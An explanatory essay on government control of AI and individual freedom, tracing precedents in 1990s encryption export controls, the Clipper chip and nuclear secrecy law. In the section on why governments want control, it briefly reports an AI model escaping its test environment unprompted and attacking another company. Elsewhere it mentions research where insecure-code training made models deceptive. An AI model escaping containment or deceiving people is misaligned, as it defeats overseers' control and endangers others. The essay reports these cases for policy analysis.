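# Government Control of AI and Individual Freedom in the Post-Human Transition

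## What government control of AI means and which freedoms it touches

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all users within hours, arguing that it had no other way to comply.

Government control of AI covers the laws, orders and informal pressure that states use to decide who may build, release and use AI systems, as well as states' use of these systems on their own citizens. Controlling AI raises harder questions about liberty than licensing aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, which governments have done for decades and few people see as a threat. People use AI to write, read, research and argue, so rules about AI are often rules about speech too. AI can also make a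 police force or tax office far more powerful. It is hard to tell when control protects people and when it leaves them at the mercy of whoever holds it. This distinction matters more if AI systems, or technologically altered people, come to far exceed the abilities of present humans.

### Three things called control

Government control over building and releasing AI models falls on developers and usually targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. Some developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. Others offer a hosted model, which users reach only through the servers of the developer or a cloud company. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied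 it, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects security officials to find that intolerable and to act before release because they cannot act afterwards.

Governments have two main tools. Pre-release approval is a rule or practice under which a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. An export control is a law requiring a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad or to foreign nationals, and the Commerce Department relied on one in June 2026. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues for approval, which a government could require before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, or before it opens hosted access. The paper uses the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as examples to follow. A drug maker, for instance, deals with its regulator from early research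 through trials to monitoring after sale, which makes a late surprise less likely.

Control over the use of AI affects the general public. A state may forbid certain questions or answers, or make people prove who they are before they can use a chatbot. Such rules can limit people's freedom to speak and to read. Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat text that a person produces with an AI model as that person's own speech, much as they protect money spent to spread a political message.

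Rules for developers can unintentionally become rules for users. Mark and Scher concede that a compulsory safety test might change what a model says on unrelated subjects. They cite research in which training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A test that covers only weapons could therefore shift a model's answers about politics. They reply that a better understanding of training could probably limit such side effects, but this depends on future research.

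Governments also use AI on citizens, in surveillance, policing and official decisions. This can threaten privacy, fair procedure and the ability to protest without fear. Restrictions on private developers do not limit this use, and a government that withholds AI from everyone but itself widens the gap between what officials and citizens can do.

### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. US courts distrust it more than any other form of control over speech and presume it unconstitutional. The suspicion goes back to England, where until 1695 nobody could lawfully print anything without the approval of state or church, according to a Congressional Research Service text in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. In 1971 the Supreme Court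 rejected, by six votes to three, the US government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, classified documents about the Vietnam War. Yet at least five justices accepted that some prior restraints could be lawful, and Justice Stewart proposed allowing them only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

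Courts treat licensing more leniently, but Mark and Scher write that a licensing scheme that touches speech must have clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and the burden of proof on the government. They conclude that a law making AI research secret would have to pass the severe test of 1971, while a requirement to get approval for model releases would count as licensing and could survive with those safeguards.

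It remains unclear whether releasing a model is expression. Mark and Scher think that the algorithms engineers write and discuss probably are, but that weights are not, because they are instructions to a machine and no human reads them. Critics reply that a language model's function is to express things, so nobody can cleanly separate its functional parts from its expressive ones. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech.

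### Two ideas of freedom

The four safeguards limit a licensing office's power to refuse on a whim, but not how often it may refuse. Whether that limit matters depends on what freedom is.

One view defines freedom as non-interference, meaning that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they choose. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave this view its standard modern form. Another view, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop, defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free if they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary power, even power that goes unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Nobody interferes with the slave day to day, so the first view implies that he has a good deal of freedom, which many people find absurd.

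Suppose an official has the power to order any AI company to cut off any user, without giving reasons or answering to a court. A nurse uses a hosted model every day, and in twenty years the official never touches her account. By the standard of non-interference she is as free as if the power did not exist, but by the standard of non-domination she has been unfree all along. The power may also affect what she does, for example if she avoids asking the model about the official's ministry. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Pettit's three conditions for domination, and her position meets them: someone has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that she is in a position to make. Pettit compares freedom to a building where every door is open and there is also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

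A law can also interfere with people without putting anyone at an official's mercy. One example is a published statute that forbids everyone to design pathogens with AI and that courts apply case by case.

Much then depends on what "arbitrary" means, and philosophers who favour non-domination disagree about it. Some call power non-arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Others require that the people subject to the power control it, directly or through representatives. A clear, stable rule from an agency that citizens have no say over meets the first standard but not the second. Discretion is not arbitrary in itself under either standard. The US central bank, for example, has a great deal of discretion but is accountable for meeting goals set by Congress.

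Some philosophers argue that non-domination is only security against interference, so the nurse's freedom falls in proportion to the chance that the official will act. Pettit answers that a benevolent master is also unlikely to interfere, but is still a master. This matters for AI because, if only the probability of interference counts, an agency's record of restraint is good evidence that people under it are free. If Pettit is right, the record is irrelevant and only a change in the agency's powers will make them freer. Non-interference still matters, though, because most people would not want to live in a community that regulated their lives down to the smallest detail, even by fair and public rules.

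Pettit's conditions fit companies as well as officials. Hamilton applies them to social media and advertising firms, whose algorithms shape what people see and do while users can hardly hold the firms to account. An AI developer that can withdraw or alter a hosted model as it pleases is in a similar position. Government control can therefore reduce domination, as long as the government is itself under control.

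### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson wrote *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) about that proviso. In Acemoglu's summary for the Atlantic Council (2024), the argument starts from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, act on their own norms and take part in politics despite resistance from officials and elites. The vertical axis shows the power of the state and the elites who run it, which includes providing public services and settling disputes as well as repression.

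When the state is much stronger than society, officials impose their wishes without any say from the public, and society grows weaker still. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. When society is much stronger than the state, which they call the Absent Leviathan, no legal system protects people from robbery and intimidation, and the state decays further. In *James Robinson*, an interview with Nick Spencer, Robinson gave China as an example of a state that dominates society, and Yemen and Lebanon as examples of the reverse. Liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, where the state is strong and society is strong enough to hold it to account.

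Inside the corridor, both sides can grow together. As officials acquire new powers, citizens organise to check them, and citizens who trust these checks let the state tax more and collect more information. Acemoglu warns that this trust is easier to destroy than to build, and that even a clever constitution cannot protect the corridor by itself.

On this account, a new state power over AI keeps a society in the corridor if courts, legislatures and the public gain the means to check it. A state too weak to stop criminals armed with AI, or to make AI companies obey the law, leaves the corridor on the other side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) presents this as the more likely danger for liberal democracies, because constitutional limits slow the government's own use of AI while private firms race ahead. It adds that governments that notice the threat will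 be tempted into a totalitarian clampdown. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that advanced AI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. The framework's weakness is that neither axis has a unit of measurement, so two people can accept all of it and still disagree about whether a given law crosses the edge.

### The post-human transition

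The graph rests on the assumption that state and society both consist of human beings. The post-human transition is the period in which beings far more capable than present humans come to exist and take over much of what humans do. They might be AIs, enhanced people, or uploaded minds (human minds running on computers). EBSCO's *Posthuman* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one basic capacity, in healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion, well beyond what a human can reach without technology. Nobody knows how wide the gap could become. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* compares present humans to chimpanzees, which lack the intelligence to understand human ambitions or philosophies.

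The transition matters for liberty because rulers have always needed people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can leak documents and workers can strike. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's (2004) argument that factory employment made democracy more likely by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If machines do the work and the policing, that leverage shrinks. Societies have sometimes left the corridor, where state and society keep each other in check, and come back. Robinson's example is Germany, where older institutions re-emerged after Nazism, but only after other states had destroyed the regime in a war.

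Control over AI might be harder to reverse. Leicht argues that governments lost their fight against private encryption because they could not contain the technology, whereas AI depends on scarce chips and huge data centres, and whoever controls those controls the technology. A government could also use its most advanced AI to monitor chip production and track rival developers. Controls that officials set up now for a real emergency could then outlast the conditions that let people resist them, a form of what writers on the long-term future call lock-in.

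Doing nothing carries a similar risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost the means to challenge or revise important decisions. This can happen without a tyrant, as institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable, and each step can be reasonable by itself.

### Why governments want control

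People who favour control usually point to one of four dangers. Cyberattack has influenced the US government most. Its June 2026 executive order on frontier models came after models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq.

Biological weapons come next in most accounts, because the skills that help a model design a medicine may also help it design a pathogen. Mark and Scher think this risk gives the government its strongest case in court. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two groups it had listed as terrorist. The justices did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

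Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Leicht reports that an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, without instruction, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mark and Scher argue that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, but that a disaster caused by a system more intelligent than humans may leave nobody able to learn from it.

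The remaining danger is private power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores how human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, and calls this a tail risk (unlikely but very bad). States also have a less public-spirited motive for controlling AI. Leicht observes that they have always moved to absorb any technology that threatens their monopoly on violence.

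These arguments support some government control but don't settle who should hold it or under what limits, and opponents focus on those questions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an office able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first on safety and eventually perhaps on speech. Leicht worries more about secrecy, because once the relevant facts are classified, outside researchers can no longer tell officials that they have misjudged a risk, which harms safety as well as liberty. Leicht regards a good deal of state control as inevitable and would divide it among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost its two models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block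 unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear process based on statute.

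## Encryption: export controls and the Clipper chip in the 1990s

People who oppose controls on AI often point to encryption, which the US government treated as a weapon for most of the 1990s and largely stopped trying to contain in 2000. Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure (an algorithm) and a secret value (a key), so that only someone with the right key can read it. Few people outside governments and armies knew the science until the 1970s. Academics then began to publish on it, and computer networks gave banks, shops and private correspondents reasons to want encryption.

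Intelligence agencies stood to lose some of their ability to eavesdrop. In the case that led to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official testified that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets deny the US government information vital to national security.

### Software on the munitions list

US law lets the president list military goods that nobody may export without a licence. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (D.D.C. 1996) describes that list, which included software for keeping information confidential alongside tanks, body armour and military radar. Americans could use any cipher at home, but "export" had a broad meaning. Under the rules that the Commerce Department took over at the end of 1996, posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as export unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out.

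Companies could avoid most of the export restrictions by selling weak encryption. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recounts in the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s* (2024) that the government reached a public agreement with the Software Publishers Association and made exceptions for two ciphers with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser within eight days by trying keys one after another on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same machines 2^88 times as long. But it was harder to get, and many Americans ended up with the export version.

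In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a computer strong encryption for e-mail. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 US customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's human-readable source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

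### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Americans would get a strong cipher, built into a chip for telephones and other devices, and the government would hold a spare key to every chip.

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key. The government split that key into two parts and gave one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an office in the Treasury. Either part alone revealed nothing about the key.
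2. When two people started a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that call and scrambled the conversation with it.
3. The chip also transmitted a 128-bit block of data for the police. The block contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, along with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number that shows whether data are intact). The chip locked the whole block with another key, common to all the chips, which the authorities held.
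4. Investigators with legal authority to tap the call would open the block, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key.
5. With the two parts combined, they could unlock the temporary key and listen.

The receiving chip refused to work unless the block passed the checksum test, which was supposed to stop people from using the cipher while keeping the police from decrypting their messages. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this test was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could generate random blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour on the hardware Blaze tried. The receiving chip would accept the fake block, and investigators who opened it would find nothing useful. The delay made the trick impractical for a live phone call, but it would work for e-mail and stored files.

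Splitting the keys protected people against a single corrupt official but much less against a determined administration, because both agencies answered to the same president. Users would have depended on the restraint of whoever held that office, which is domination in Philip Pettit's sense. Few people outside government bought the chip. Officials spent the rest of the decade proposing variants in which companies would hold the spare keys, but foreign customers had little reason to want those either.

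### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

While the Clipper proposal was failing in the market, three people challenged the export rules in court. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers, needed an export licence. The department answered within three weeks that it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classed it as a "defense article". He lost two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

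Karn lost in court too. Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the executive branch put on the munitions list, so Judge Charles Richey could consider only the constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code on the disk was speech. He ruled that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, regardless of the ideas on it, so the rule only had to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Karn objected that the control was pointless because the software was already available abroad, but Richey declined to look into this because he regarded it as a foreign-policy judgement for the president. Richey also found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because Karn had conceded that getting working software out of the book took more time and effort. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because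 licensing had moved to another department, but it neither reversed nor vacated the ruling, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later recorded.

Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long that turned any such function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper about it and instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department gave up its claim to the paper a few months later.

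On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that code is still expression even though a computer can use it. Because the rules controlled expression before publication, the majority treated them as a prior restraint and found that they fell far short of the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse any application they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could suspend the deadline by referring the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, which was the test the Supreme Court had set for such bans in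 the Pentagon Papers case.

The ruling relied partly on evidence that people had begun to censor themselves. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, testified that he had held back his work for fear of breaking the rules. Software sellers had told the National Research Council, which advises the government, that they avoided criticising officials who controlled their licences. The government gave assurances of good faith, but the judges held that unlimited discretion intimidates people even if nobody abuses it.

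The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought the majority had wrongly treated a tool as expression. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is conduct that is only occasionally expressive. The majority itself emphasised that much software is not expressive, and took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

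Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an order of 30 September, the Ninth Circuit set aside the May opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000. Some accounts say the case ended in a settlement, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* shows that Bernstein then challenged the new rules and lost in July 2003, when the district judge held that he had no standing to sue.

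Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, as it protects a musical score that most people cannot read. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government proves that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. Here too, the export rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether they passed this test.

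### How much precedent is left

The surviving law gives code less protection than is suggested by "code is speech", the slogan activists drew from these cases. The Ninth Circuit's opinion binds no court. The Sixth Circuit's ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it covers only source code and allows the government to win some cases. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

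The newest appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is narrower still. It concerned computer files for printing untraceable plastic guns. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who invokes the amendment must show that the particular use of code a law restricts is expressive. The company that published the files had said too little about them to meet that standard. In a petition docketed in August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is covered without further proof that it is expressive.

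### The relaxation of 2000 and its leftovers

The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax the export controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review. Anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government. The licence requirement remained in principle, with wide exceptions.

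Commercial interests explain much of the change. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, said in her security conference talk *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that the Clinton administration wanted American companies to dominate a worldwide internet economy. Online trade needed encryption, and foreign customers were unlikely to buy products that the US government could open. The controls were also becoming less effective as strong encryption software spread abroad, as Karn had argued. The lawsuits may have added pressure. By changing the rules when it did, the government avoided a ruling from the larger Ninth Circuit panel, although the timing does not prove that this was its purpose.

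In 2015 many web servers still supported the export-grade ciphers of the 1990s, although the policy behind them had ended. That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK (short for "factoring RSA export keys"). When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on which cipher to use. An attacker sitting between them could change the browser's request so that the server answered with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug in Safari, Android's browser and others made them accept it. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Factoring a 512-bit number took seven or eight hours on rented computers and cost about 100 dollars.

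Scans by the University of Michigan found that the attack could be used against 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trust, 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted connections, and 9.6% of the million most popular web domains. The National Security Agency's public website was also vulnerable. Export controls meant to weaken foreigners' encryption were still weakening Americans' encryption 15 years after officials relaxed them.

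### How far the analogy with AI holds

The encryption controls failed mainly because anyone could copy what they covered. Snuffle fits on four pages, and a competent programmer can write a strong cipher from a textbook description. But a hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so one government letter was enough to cut off everyone's access to two models in June 2026. Frontier models also depend on scarce advanced chips, which Anton Leicht thinks make control feasible this time.

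Critics doubt that restricting AI is feasible for long. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that three years of tightening chip restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. Karn made the same argument about encryption software that was already abroad. For AI, the strength of that argument depends on how far behind rival models are and for how long. Encryption did not raise that question, because a cipher published in Helsinki worked as well as one from California.

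Encryption also differs from AI in the harm it can enable. It hides information, and officials feared criminals and spies whom they could no longer overhear. An AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it. The Lawfare article concedes that a strong model whose safeguards failed could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure. The standard defence of encryption, that everyone is safer when everyone has it, therefore applies only partly to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, cites security experts who want the best models so they can repair flaws before attackers use them. Whether such a model helps defenders more than attackers is a factual question, and the answer could change from one model to the next.

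The failure of export-grade ciphers is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. FREAK worked because two computers negotiated which cipher to use, and an attacker could force them onto the weakest option that both still supported. Models don't negotiate this way, and a weakened version for foreign users would not make the stronger one less secure. The Clipper chip is a closer warning, because if officials required a hidden means of access to every model, outsiders could look for it just as Blaze did.

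Open-weight models most closely resemble the encryption of the 1990s, because no government can recall them and people who run them at home keep their questions private. In an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, supporters compare them to the open-source software on which American companies built much of the internet economy. So far, US policy has mostly not restricted them. A Commerce Department rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, it exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits currently outweighed the risks. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the newer voluntary safety review apparently also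 excludes open-weight models, including capable Chinese ones that many American companies use.

The comparison between encryption software and AI models is imperfect, because a model is easy to copy but hard to make. Zimmermann's readers rebuilt PGP from what he published, but a student could not rebuild a frontier model from a published description. Officials who wanted to stop a release would therefore need to deal with only a few well-known companies, provided that they acted beforehand and that every other government with capable developers did the same.

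### Are model weights speech?

EFF argues that courts in the 1990s recognised software as a way to share ideas and know-how, and that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. It accepts that the risks may eventually justify limited regulation, but considers export controls especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues against extending the Bernstein ruling to weights. He reads the case as establishing only that something can be speech even though it is code. People write source code partly for other people, whereas weights, as Mark and Scher also argue, are only instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to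 explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

The book in Karn's case could be exported because people could read it, but printed model weights would be useful only for scanning back into a computer. A model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages at 1,000 weights to a page.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, although most people use hosted models and never need the weights. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win. There is arguably a third exception for researchers who study weights to learn how models work, since they might be able to show the expressive use that the Third Circuit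 asks for. A company that releases a model for customers to run would find that harder to show.

Rozenshtein's reading of the case law is stronger than that of *The Open Weight Paradox*. The paper claims that courts have consistently protected code and apply the strictest test to bans on publishing it, but the Second Circuit used a milder test, the Sixth Circuit described the same milder test, and the Third Circuit has now refused to assume that code is protected. EFF's complaint about vague standards is stronger in principle, but its legal force depends on whether weights are speech. The Ninth Circuit could condemn the licensing office's unlimited discretion because the office was controlling expression. If weights are not speech, a developer who is refused a licence is in a position closer to that of Karn, who could challenge the classification itself only by appealing to the department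 that had made it. Congress could fix this by writing deadlines, standards and judicial review into a licensing statute, without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech.

### Encryption without privacy

Whittaker accepts that the relaxation was a win, but argues that it did not bring privacy. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for internet commerce endorsed advertising as the industry's source of income and did not limit how companies tracked people. Companies quickly adopted encryption to protect payments, but large e-mail providers never made PGP a standard feature. In Whittaker's account, the activists treated the state as the only threat and left decisions about privacy to businesses that profited from surveillance. Governments could then ask those businesses for the data. Whittaker's example is Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after Meta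 gave police unencrypted messages about an abortion.

Bernstein replied that this gets the causes wrong. Internet commerce was already booming under the controls, when about 95% of encrypted web connections relied on breakable 512-bit keys. Amazon's revenue grew from under 16 million dollars in 1996 to 1.64 billion in 1999. Credit agencies and marketing firms kept computerised files on Americans in the 1960s, and Facebook reached half a billion users in 2010, when it reportedly did not encrypt their connections. Bernstein also denied that the activists ignored companies. A well-known 1993 manifesto warned against trusting governments or corporations with privacy. His larger worry is that people who see a trade-off between fighting state and corporate surveillance will do nothing about either.

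Bernstein is more convincing about the cause, because Whittaker doesn't explain how keeping the controls would have held back the tracking industry. But Bernstein's evidence supports Whittaker's other claim, that strong encryption was never enough to stop that industry. The same could happen with AI, because even if the courts struck down every control on hosted models, users would still depend on companies that can read their questions and cut off their accounts.

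### Message scanning in Europe

Whittaker saw the contest over encryption returning in the EU and the UK, where it was still unresolved at the start of 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse. Supporters argue that without such searches, encryption prevents companies from detecting a grave crime. But with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so a service could comply only by checking messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted services. In November 2025 the member states' governments also dropped compulsory scanning and backed permanently allowing companies to scan voluntarily. The two institutions then had to negotiate a common text.

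The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 already allows the regulator Ofcom to require scanning technology, although ministers said that Ofcom would not use the power until scanning was technically feasible. In early 2025, the government used a separate surveillance law to secretly order Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. American officials announced that August that the UK had dropped the demand, but by October British newspapers were reporting a new one, limited to users in the UK. Whittaker maintains that nobody can weaken a network in one country without weakening it everywhere. Apple's withdrawal kept the feature intact for everyone else but left British users with less protection. Such orders are also harder to check than the Clipper chip was. Blaze could find the chip's flaw because he had the hardware,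 whereas a company that receives a British order is not allowed to reveal that it exists.

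## Nuclear research: secrecy imposed by law

Supporters of strict control over AI can point to nuclear weapons. The US government has kept the knowledge of how to build them secret by law since 1946, and only nine countries have them today. Mark and Scher take this law as the precedent for making some AI research secret.

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. Before the United States entered the war, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back some of their own papers because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite too, but got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

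### Secret from the moment of discovery

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian commission and created a legal category called restricted data. Since the act was revised in 1954, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified.

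Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data need no such decision. If a physicist works out a new weapon principle at home from library books, the idea is secret from the moment he or she thinks of it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". As James Goodale, the New York Times's chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), the government could stop a publication without showing that anyone had classified or leaked the information. The information only had to fit the definition, and the publisher had to have "reason to believe" that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

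Congress controlled nuclear material even more tightly. Under the 1946 Act the government owned all fissile material in the country. The 1954 Act let companies run nuclear power plants under licence, but they could not own the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The 1954 Act also allowed officials to share restricted data with industry and to declassify whatever they could release without "undue risk" to defence.

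### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote it, later told a law school symposium that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons (Morland, 2005). He argued that ordinary citizens could not form an opinion about the weapons without such information. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he pieced the design together from public sources and interviews with scientists who did not realise what he was after.

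According to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

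Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not regard the article as a set of instructions, because building the bomb requires a large, advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were a history of past decisions and were not covered by a specific statute against publication.

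Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. People who want to restrict AI before a disaster often reason the same way. This reasoning is hard to limit, because a judge who accepts it will side with the government whenever officials describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. Warren found that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", but the danger he described depended on another country choosing to build the bomb, having the industry to do it, and then using it.

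The lawsuit also drew attention to the secret. According to EBSCO's summary of the case, experts on both sides agreed that Morland's information was accurate and disagreed only about the harm of publishing it. While the injunction was in force, the Madison newspaper Press Connection published a letter describing the bomb. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* lists such publications among the events that led the government to abandon the case. An appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the editors wrote in The Progressive's *The 'secret' revealed* (1979) that they had printed the article without changing a comma.

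No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the born-secret provisions still stand. Officials have sometimes been more restrained since. When the physicist Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, wrote a history of the project, the Department of Energy asked him to make extensive cuts but did not try to compel him. He published the book despite its objections, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015).

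### Secrecy or scarcity

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. By 1979, some 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one, and there are still no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon of any kind. Mark and Scher attribute this partly to secrecy, though they acknowledge that its effect may have been indirect.

Much of the evidence suggests that scarce material mattered more than secrecy in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, three years after Congress passed the secrecy law. The investor Ben Horowitz, who opposes similar secrecy for AI, said in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026) that the Russians had even obtained the trigger mechanism. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design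 an atomic bomb from public information, and the laboratory thought their design would work. Since Morland's article appeared, only India and North Korea have joined the original five countries in claiming to have tested a hydrogen bomb, although the Secretary of Defense had sworn that publication would substantially increase the risk of such weapons spreading.

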